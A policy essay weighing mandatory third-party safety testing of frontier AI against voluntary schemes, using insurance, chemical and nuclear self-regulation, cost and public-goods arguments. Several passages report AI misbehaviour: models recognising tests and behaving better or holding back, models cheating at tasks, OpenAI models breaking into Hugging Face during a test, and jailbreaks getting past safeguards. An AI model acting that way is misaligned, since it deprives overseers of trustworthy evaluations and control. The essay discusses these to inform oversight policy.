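This proposal deals with several weaknesses of a purely voluntary scheme. A developer cannot stay out or choose a lenient insurer, and the insurer loses money if it misjudges the danger. But the insurer has to estimate risks that have no history. Trout reviewed how insurers have coped with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. They did fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, and badly with those they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that governments foresaw those no better. Even a crude premium, based on how widely a company's models are used, might discourage the company from releasing them too quickly.

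The insurer also has no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy limit. If a disaster could cost $20 billion and the policy pays at most $2 billion, neither the insurer nor a developer without other assets has a financial reason to worry about the remaining $18 billion. Trout suspects that beyond a certain size of loss, a higher limit would add little to anyone's safety efforts. He also accepts that private regulation might discourage the government from developing its own expertise, but notes that the two can work together.

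### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two American industries set up their own safety schemes after disasters that damaged their reputations. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, later introduced Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Only the association's members had to take part, though other chemical companies also stood to benefit if the public came to trust the industry more.

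*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) examined whether the programme reduced pollution. It used the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government, covering more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and industry. It found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

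King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. Members assessed their own progress, the association did not require outside certification until the following decade, and it was reluctant to expel anyone. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much of the work. Members and non-members also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the programme slowed anyone's progress. The comparison was possible only because the law required both groups to report their emissions.

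The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that taking part more than halved the likelihood of an accident at a plant. This may be because a company loses a lot when its plant explodes, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from its routine pollution. If the same is true of AI, voluntary schemes should work better against failures that embarrass or bankrupt the developer than against harm that nobody can trace back to it.

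The nuclear industry's scheme had more force. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant, usually about every two years, and grades what they find. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, expresses the operators' fear that one more bad accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

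INPO did not publish its grades, but it revealed them at meetings of the operators' chief executives, so a poor performer faced the disapproval of its peers. The grades could also affect an operator's insurance premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed up these pressures with its power to fine an operator or close its plant.

Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much that agency mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure removed the company's top executives only after this shutdown, when INPO wrote a damning letter to the owner's board.

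American reactors became more reliable after INPO was created, but federal rules also became stricter in those years, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Its members were unusually willing to share what they knew, because most sold electricity in separate regions and did not compete for customers. AI developers compete for customers and researchers, and some can release a model without a licence or any inspection.

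### Voluntary schemes for AI

The federal government's testing agreements are the nearest American equivalent of a club for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind has since made one too. The institute later became CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and has since been renamed again. A developer gets free advice from government specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies are not allowed to know, and may also hope for good relations with officials. These benefits seem to be enough for several leading companies to join, but a developer can stay out or leave without breaking any law, and the agreements do not by themselves give the government power to stop a release. The voluntary framework under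 the June 2026 executive order has the same limitation.

The European Union's code of practice offers a clearer reward. A developer that follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that does not sign has to show this by other means and can expect more questions. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, shortly before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

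Meta still had to comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It had declined one way of complying and had to find another. The high number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that developers will join a scheme when they have no legal duty. It does suggest that a voluntary code can make a mandate easier for companies to accept, by giving them some choice about how to meet it.

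The White House accord of September 2026 has wide support among American developers but no comparable law behind it. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour;
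- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This goes further than Responsible Care did in its early years, because outsiders are involved from the start. But there is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can choose its own auditor, who mainly checks whether the company's controls work as intended. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Until those standards exist, a company whose controls are designed to achieve little could still get a good report.

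The accord also gives its members very little that outsiders cannot have. Members can attend the meetings and say they signed, but they get no legal protection, guaranteed contracts or cheaper insurance. Their main reason to keep the promise may be fear of legislation. The text allows that its measures might one day become law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Yet Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and described the accord as morally binding, so a company that breaks it has little to fear from him, though it might have more to fear from Congress or the states. For now, no American law requires a company to hire the external auditor it promised.

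## The argument that a mandate costs more than it gains

A law could require every developer to hire an outside tester without making anyone safer. In the example with five developers, a $30 million test is worth $50 million to the developers combined and $60 million to the public. Suppose testers miss half of the problems they should find, which halves those benefits. Each test is then worth $55 million in total, so society still gains from it. But if all five developers test, each spends $30 million and gets $25 million back, so they would all prefer that nobody tested. On these figures, the free-rider argument fails if tests deliver less than 60% of their expected benefit, and the argument from outside risk fails below about 27%.

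Opponents of a mandate can argue that real tests may not reach even the lower figure, and that a mandate has drawbacks the example leaves out, such as delay and political interference.

### How well tests predict danger

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who test models for a living. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes several. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She added that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system of several agents working together.

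Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the example of an agent asked to book a flight in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. A model that breaks into a practice network has still shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But good behaviour is much weaker evidence, and a model that fails to break in may have held back.

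An unreliable test could even do harm by reassuring people. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and testers catch 5 of them. Of the 95 models they clear, 5 are still dangerous. The tests have roughly halved the risk from a released model, but a hospital that treats clearance as proof of safety may drop precautions that would have protected it better.

Evaluators still think their work is useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

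A mandate could also improve the tests, many of which are poor for mostly practical rather than scientific reasons. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. A standard adopted by several evaluation groups says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, blames the fact that developers give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

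Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be. Twenty days of full access would probably uncover more than four days of limited access, but no amount of access will by itself stop a model from recognising a test. His proposal therefore works better for testing what a model can do, or whether its safeguards hold, than for testing how it will behave when it is not being tested.

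### Too few testers

The American government currently has little capacity to run a mandate. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the government's testing centre, the former CAISI, $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. AP puts this at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. A loan from a federal technology fund raises the American figure to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the larger figure and reports that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

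The think tank IFP estimated in May 2026 that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. IFP puts the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 specialists if the centre spent nothing on computing or anything else.

A mandate would add to testers' workload. A team that spent 20 working days on each model could test about 12 a year. If the projections that Crowell & Moring cite are right, nearly 60 new models a year will pass the Illinois threshold between 2027 and 2030. Testing them all would take five teams, each with experts in several kinds of danger. If there were only one team, developers would face a growing queue unless it tested each model less thoroughly.

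Private evaluators also face shortages. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He told Axios that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Information about 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not including the cost of running the test.

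The government could afford all this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose bill would give the centre $20 million a year, thinks it needs about $100 million. If five developers shared IFP's $84 million through a levy, each would pay about $17 million a year. Hiring experts quickly would be harder. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. This hiring difficulty is a good reason to begin with the few most capable models, but a weaker reason to have no mandate.

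More money from developers could also make testers less independent. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its free use of their products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also chose who tested each model, a developer could not reward a lenient tester with more work.

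### Money, delay and smaller developers

Tests have been cheap compared with training. Wilson (2024) estimated in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent training Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Tests have become more expensive since then, judging by the price of unpublished flaws, but so has training. Wilson cited a forecast that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2027. Even the $30 million test in the example, which includes repairs, would be 3% of that.

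Delaying a model's release may cost a developer far more than the safety test itself. Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, makes this argument in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. He wrote it shortly before joining OpenAI, and he is affiliated with Fathom, which has its own name for the private auditors he proposes. Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profits shrink. He also warns that investors have built data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world, and that much of this investment could be wasted if the government lets only a hundred companies use the best models.

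Suppose a model earns $50 million a week for 26 weeks, until a rival matches it and the profit disappears. If a test delays the release by four weeks but doesn't delay the rival, the developer loses $200 million, about 850 times Wilson's estimate for the test itself. If a mandate delays the rival by four weeks too, the developer still gets its 26 weeks of profit. At an interest rate of 10%, receiving that $1.3 billion four weeks late costs it about $10 million. Its customers also wait four weeks for a better product. The developer would again lose $200 million if the law didn't cover a strong rival.

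Ball adds that developers need large numbers of people to use a model before they can learn how to make safeguards both strict and usable. If nobody can release the model, that learning stops. A limited release, like the one in the two-stage policy of Guerreiro and colleagues, would preserve some of it.

Developers could shorten the delay by letting testers start during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, favours early testing because he thinks a capable model with bad aims could do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, during a safety test. A mandate that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent this. If a mandate led to more tests of this kind, it could also cause more such accidents unless testers contained the models better.

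A fixed compliance cost also creates a jump in expenses at Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million. If the full duties cost $30 million a year, a company that grew from $490 million to $510 million would gain $20 million in revenue but spend $30 million on compliance. It would have a reason to stop growing or sell to a larger rival. A higher threshold would shift the jump to larger companies, which could afford it more easily, but the duties would cover fewer models. A levy that rose gradually with revenue would avoid the jump.

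Wilson replies that small companies stay out of this market because training is expensive, and that testing adds too little to the cost to matter. This is convincing if testing costs $235,000, but less so if it costs $30 million, which is 38% of what GPT-4 cost to train. Wilson's argument also depends on the threshold covering only expensive models. Ball points out that a capability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less within 18 months. Lawmakers will then have to leave some dangerous models outside the rule or extend it to much smaller companies.

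### Approval by another name

Ball is at least as worried about who decides. When the White House set up its voluntary testing framework in June 2026, it insisted in a fact sheet that this was not mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, as The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) recounts. Within weeks the government had suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Ball concludes that voluntary testing had become compulsory approval in practice. He writes that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get that approval, so every request would be refused.

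Politics seems to have mattered more than testing. According to Transformer, the decision about Fable came out of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The government's testing centre had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its findings seem to have mattered little. In April the White House had removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, though others thought closer ties could bring the centre more money and prominence.

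An official who can withhold approval can use that power to help a friendly company or punish a hostile one. Large developers may also be able to shape the requirements to suit what they already do. Ball also sees a danger in letting only a chosen few use the best models, since those few would mostly be people and institutions that are already powerful, including the government.

Yet all of this happened without a testing mandate. Sexton replies that in practice the government already has a standing veto over releases, and that a law could limit it. He wants decisions to block a model to be temporary, reversible where possible, and as public as security allows. Published criteria would also give a rejected developer a basis for challenging the decision in court.

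This is a strong reply to people who think having no law keeps politics out. But Sexton admits that a law giving the executive branch authority over releases could invite more interference of the kind Fable faced. Lawmakers could require tests without giving anyone the power to block a release, but a developer could then ignore a bad result.

### Ball's proposal to audit companies

Ball would have private auditors examine the company instead of having officials approve each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had already argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A developer produces many models, and Ball expects that future ones may change daily or differ for every user. Developers also use unreleased models to build their next ones, so some of the danger depends on how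 they run their own research, which a rule covering only released models would miss.

His proposal has four parts:

1. Each large developer publishes a safety framework under a federal law modelled on those of California, New York and Illinois.
2. The government licenses private auditors, which might specialise in cyberattacks, biology or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. The auditors check whether the developer follows its framework and how it controls the models it uses internally, perhaps continuously and with the help of AI.
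4. Over several years, the auditors and the government turn what they learn into common standards.

Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay more than the government, buy computing power faster and perhaps win acceptance in other countries. He leaves open whether the largest developers should be required to get certified or be offered legal protection and government contracts for doing so voluntarily. He therefore does not oppose every mandate, since compulsory certification would bind all of these developers.

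An audit of the company need not delay any particular release, so the proposal answers the objection about delay well. It does less to address unreliable tests, because the auditors would begin by checking a developer against its own framework. Ball calls this a legitimate criticism but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard and that the leading developers are best placed to write a good one. He may be right, but newcomers could then have to meet standards based on what the incumbents already do. The auditors would also depend on developers' fees, and Sexton warns that badly designed auditing could turn them into rubber stamps.

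### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a minimum safety standard can leave a product less safe than no standard. In this setup, a generalist company makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. Each company decides how much to improve the product's performance and its safety, and they share the revenue.

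The regulator announces its standards before either company acts. It can set a minimum for the generalist's model, for the finished product or for both. The generalist then acts before the specialist, knowing that the specialist must bring the finished product up to standard or abandon it.

In one of their examples, revenue equals performance plus safety, and the two companies split it equally. Raising safety by *x* costs a company *x*². With no rule, each company raises safety by 0.25, because beyond that point its half of the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

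Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 in the finished product and holds only the specialist responsible. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the generalist stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The generalist used to earn 0.25 from safety and spend 0.0625, for a net gain of 0.1875. If it spends nothing, it gets half of 0.4, which is 0.2. It therefore stops investing, the specialist does no more than the rule requires, and safety falls to 0.4.

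| Minimum for the generalist | Minimum for the finished product | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the rule binds only the specialist in this example, safety falls if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the generalist does better by carrying on as before. Above it, the specialist has to make the product safer than it would have been without a rule. Adding a small minimum for the generalist does not prevent the fall in safety. If the generalist had to add 0.1 and the finished product had to reach 0.4, the generalist would gain 0.19 by adding exactly 0.1, which is more than the 0.1875 it would gain by carrying on as before.

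In the last row of the table, both companies face demanding standards, and each company's net gain from safety rises from 0.1875 without a rule to 0.25, because each can spend more on safety knowing that the other must too. Laufer and colleagues show that, in a wide range of cases with costs of this general form, rules can backfire and better ones can benefit both companies. They also find that a rule never backfires if it binds only the generalist.

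The laws in California, New York and Illinois bind the companies that make general-purpose models, so they are unlikely to backfire in this way. A law that made hospitals and banks responsible for the AI they use, but placed no duties on the companies that supply it, would be more likely to backfire. Backfiring also requires that customers already pay for some safety, because otherwise there is no spending to reduce. Customers pay mostly for their own safety, so this is more of a concern for everyday reliability than for catastrophes.

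The model leaves out competition among generalists or among specialists, and Laufer and colleagues have not worked out how large the effect would usually be. They also assume that the specialist cannot make the product less safe, although adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards.

### Which objections a better law could meet

Some of these objections would remain even if a law gave testers enough time, a proper budget and published criteria. Tests cannot detect a danger that researchers do not yet know how to measure, and a four-week wait has drawbacks even when every developer waits. These objections apply to any mandate, but they justify rejecting one only if its drawbacks outweigh the harm the tests prevent. A shortage of staff, secret criteria, political favouritism and a rule aimed at the wrong company are reasons to amend or reject a particular law.

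Opponents can fairly answer that the law Congress passes may not require good tests. In the example with five developers, a mandate with good tests gains everyone $400 million per round of releases, and a mandate whose tests find nothing wastes $150 million. If the only alternative is no mandate, passing one is worthwhile when the chance of good tests is above 27%.

That chance would have to be higher if a bad law also kept a better one from passing later. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that his "big concern" was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". Lawmakers could reduce this danger by making a mandate expire unless they voted to renew it.

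## How much one untested developer gains, and how much it undoes

In the example with five developers, each test adds the same amount to everyone's safety, however many others test. The benefits of real safety work may not add up this way. Four careful developers might give the public most of the protection that five would, or almost none of it, and against some dangers one careful developer is enough. How much a developer gains by opting out, and how much harm it does, depends on which case applies.

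### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out these three cases in 1983. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city's defences. In the sum case, the city has a single wall whose strength depends on the total work of its builders. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

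Varian finds that if nobody coordinates the builders, the one who gains most relative to the cost does all the work in both the sum and best-shot cases, and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case nobody free rides, because a builder who does less than the others lowers the wall for himself too. But nobody does more than the least motivated builder either, since the extra height would be useless.

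More builders can therefore make the city safer or less safe. If their costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone with low costs, which helps when safety depends on everyone's combined effort, but also someone with high costs, which hurts when safety depends on the lowest point.

People seem to behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute to shared goods of all three kinds. Free riding was least common with a weakest link and most common with a best shot.

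Barrett (2007) applied the same division to goods that countries supply to the whole world. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of their efforts. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, since one country that fails to vaccinate can keep the disease alive. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one capable country is enough. In Barrett's table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, agreements on single best efforts are not normally hard to enforce, though countries may have to settle who pays. Weakest-link goods usually need universal minimum standards, which are harder to enforce.

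AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used the table to classify work on superintelligent AI. It classified technical research on controlling such AI as a single best effort, because one country could do it for everyone. But it classified a government's decision not to seize the technology's benefits for itself as "mutual restraint", Barrett's category for goods that countries supply by holding back.

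### When each model carries its own risk

An AI model might cause a disaster through its own failure, for example by escaping its developer's control. Let each of five models have a 2% chance of causing a disaster if nobody tests it, and a 0.5% chance after testing and repairs. If the models fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

- 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, if no developer tests;
- 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5%, if all five test;
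- 1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.98, or 3.9%, if one opts out.

Universal testing cuts the risk by 7.1 percentage points. A single developer that opts out still gets 5.7 points of that reduction, or about 79%, without paying for a test. But opting out raises everyone's risk by about 59%, from 2.5% to 3.9%, and the untested model accounts for about half of the remaining risk.

Both percentages describe the same 1.5 points of extra risk. The 79% compares them with the large risk that testing removes, and the 59% compares them with the small risk that is left. People who object to free riding will tend to quote the 79%, while those who worry about the public will tend to quote the 59%.

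In a larger industry, each developer can claim more plausibly that its own test hardly matters. With 20 developers and the same risks per model, one that opts out gets 94% of the full risk reduction and raises everyone's risk by only 14%. But if all 20 skip testing for that reason, the chance of a disaster is 33% instead of 9.5%.

As in the earlier example of a shared reputation, part of the extra risk falls on rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result with a mathematical model of two developers, either of which could cause a catastrophe that ruins both. Even a developer that fully accounts for its own possible ruin releases too early, because it ignores the possible ruin of the other developer.

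The figures for five and 20 developers hold only if the models fail independently, and they may not. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. Counting companies may therefore overstate how different their models are.

At the extreme, all five models might share one hidden weakness. Say there is a 2% chance that such a weakness exists and would cause a disaster, and that testing would find and fix it three times out of four. The risk is then 2% if nobody tests and 0.5% if everybody does. If one developer opts out, the risk is still 2%, because its model keeps the weakness even if the other four remove it. The total risk is lower than with independent failures, but a single developer can undo the whole benefit of testing.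 The more alike the models are, the closer this comes to a weakest-link problem, in which the least-tested model determines the total risk.

### When misusers can choose their model

A criminal who wants help with an attack will choose the model that helps most. Suppose there are five AI developers, and 100 criminal groups each want to use AI to break into a hospital's network. Ten groups would succeed with the best model if it had no safeguards, and one would succeed if it had good ones. If all five developers test and strengthen their safeguards, one attack succeeds. If one developer opts out and its model is as capable as the others, all the groups use that model and ten attacks succeed.

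The other four developers have then paid for safeguards that prevent nothing. The fifth has undone the reduction in the risk of attack, so it has no benefit to free ride on.

In the payoff example, a developer was $20 million better off skipping its test. If the same benefits arrived only when all five developers tested, skipping would leave it $20 million worse off, as under the agreement that all five must join. But the sceptical developer would still refuse to test, and the other four would then have no reason to keep testing. Some developers' safety policies already contain marginal-risk clauses, which let them relax safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model without them.

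Varian shows that making one firm pay for every failure works when that firm can prevent failures most cheaply. It works badly in the weakest-link case, where every firm must take care, because firms that expect full compensation have no reason to do so. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to meet a set standard. Each firm then does best by meeting the standard if the others do. This gives some support to common safeguard requirements for AI, at least against misuse.

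Someone who switches to a less guarded model in order to misuse it may have to accept a less capable one. In the example, if only four groups would succeed with the fifth developer's model, the other developers' safeguards still prevent six of the nine attacks that safeguards at every developer would prevent.

Government tests have found large differences in both safeguards and ability. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. In 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped testers with offensive cyber operations without resistance, according to The Decoder. But it was much less capable than its American rivals. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached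 step 17 on average, while NIST put the best American models at 28.5.

The gap in ability closes with time. CAISI, the government testing centre, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It later found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, had similar cyber abilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Safeguards on the best models may therefore delay a given kind of misuse by months rather than prevent it. The delay helps if software makers and hospitals use it to repair their systems, but it helps much less against dangers that take years to prepare for.

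There is less evidence on whether misusers switch models when one refuses them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video-making models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same name describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model. Both combined models rather than leaving a strict one for a lax one. Combining them could be worse, because a misuser could get the harmless-looking parts of a job from the most capable model and only the rest from one without safeguards.

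### When one developer's work is enough

A developer that finds a flaw in a widely used program can report it, and the repair protects everyone who installs it. The other developers gain nothing by finding the same flaw. If a search costs $2 million and always succeeds, five developers that each run one spend $10 million in total, when a single $2 million search would have led to the same repair.

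In practice searches often fail, so some repetition is worthwhile. If each search independently has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, two searches find it 84% of the time and five find it 99% of the time. The second search adds 24 percentage points, but the fifth adds only about 1.5. If the models tend to overlook the same flaws, as their shared wrong answers suggest they might, even the second search adds less than 24 points.

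Free riding is a serious problem here, since each developer would rather wait for another to search. But a law that makes everyone do the same search would be wasteful, so opponents of a mandate have a good argument about duplication in this case. It would be cheaper to choose the one or two developers best placed to search and share the cost through a levy or public funds.

Research on how to test models is similar. Once someone invents a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, everyone could use it. Trout points out that such research has high initial costs and also benefits other companies, which is the usual reason for public research grants. His compulsory insurance scheme would be another way to fund it.

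The argument about duplication does not apply to testing the models themselves. One company can invent a test that all five use, but running it on one company's model reveals little about whether another's is dangerous, unless the two models are nearly identical. A law could therefore fund the development of one shared test and still require each developer to run it on its own model.

### When one firm's carelessness discourages another

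Even when a developer tests mainly to protect itself, its reason to test can depend on how careful its rivals are. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 had entered the baggage system in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without being inspected.

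In their example with two airlines, an airline that doesn't screen its bags has a 0.2 chance of losing a plane to a bomb in a bag it checked in itself, and a 0.1 chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. A bombed airline loses 1,000, and a second bomb adds nothing to the loss. The probabilities are far higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves an airline 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. If the other does not, there is a 10% chance that one of the other airline's bags will destroy the first airline's plane anyway, and the money spent on screening is then wasted. Screening therefore saves only 0.9 × 200, or 180.

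| Cost of screening | Does an airline screen? | Are both better off if both screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Yes, whatever the other does | Yes |
| 180 to 200 | Only if the other does | Yes |
| 200 to 280 | No | Yes |
| Above 280 | No | No |

When screening costs 190, each airline screens only if it expects the other to. Each pays 190 if both screen and has an expected loss of 280 if neither does. Either situation can last because neither airline gains by changing its behaviour alone.

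A law would be easy to enforce at that price, because each airline would want to comply once it believed the other would. A trade association that both trusted might do just as well as a government. At prices between 200 and 280, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the five developers in the payoff example, and each would break the rule if it could get away with it.

AI companies may be less like airlines, where a bomb destroys one plane, than like computers on a network, where a virus can spread from one machine to all the others. With five computers and the same figures, precautions are worth 200 to an owner whose neighbours are all careful, 162 if two of them are careless, and 131 if all four are. If precautions cost 150, no owner wants to be the first to take them. But once two owners have, precautions are worth 162 to each of the others, so they all take them too. Kunreuther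 and Heal call this tipping. It suggests that a voluntary scheme could sometimes succeed by persuading a few developers to start. But on a very large network where nobody else takes precautions, they are worth almost nothing to a single owner.

This account fits AI best where companies share a reputation. A company that expects a careless rival to discredit the whole industry has less reason to protect its own name. Trout largely assumed this shared reputation, but *The AI Double Standard* (2024) provides some experimental evidence for it. In the first of two experiments, 720 people judged a chatbot or a human assistant that had behaved immorally. They thought worse of both that assistant and its group (chatbots or human assistants in general). Together, the two experiments suggested that people judge AI more harshly than humans in this way. However, the experiments measured moral attitudes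 rather than what people buy or how they vote.

Mathematical models of AI races give some further reason to think that carelessness can last. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Racing remains a stable outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar game by Fudenberg and Koh in which a low risk of disaster sustains permanent racing and a high risk rules it out. Higher stakes also rule out carelessness in the airline example. If the loss rises from 1,000 to 2,000, screening is worth at least 360, so an airline that could screen for 190 would do so whatever the other airline did.

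### Which benefits developers could withhold

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses how far AI safety is a public good. It separates the safety that everyone wants from the resources that produce it. No one can be excluded from the benefits of a low risk of catastrophe, but access to computing power, research money and specialists can be restricted, and two projects cannot use the same specialist at the same time.

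Blomquist and colleagues also apply Barrett's categories to AI. They treat the joint development of testing standards as a sum of efforts, basic safety and monitoring in every country as a weakest link, and breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification as a best shot. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended. They offer these as possible applications and do not measure how well the categories fit. A testing mandate would produce benefits of all three kinds, which are sorted in more detail in the table below.

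| Benefit of testing | How developers' efforts combine | Could members withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer disasters from models' own failures | Mostly a sum, if failures are independent | No |
| Less deliberate misuse | Close to a weakest link among equally capable models | No |
| Repaired software | Best shot | Only early warning of the flaw |
| Test methods and safeguard designs | Best shot | Yes, until others copy or rediscover them |
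| Incident reports | Mostly a sum | Yes |
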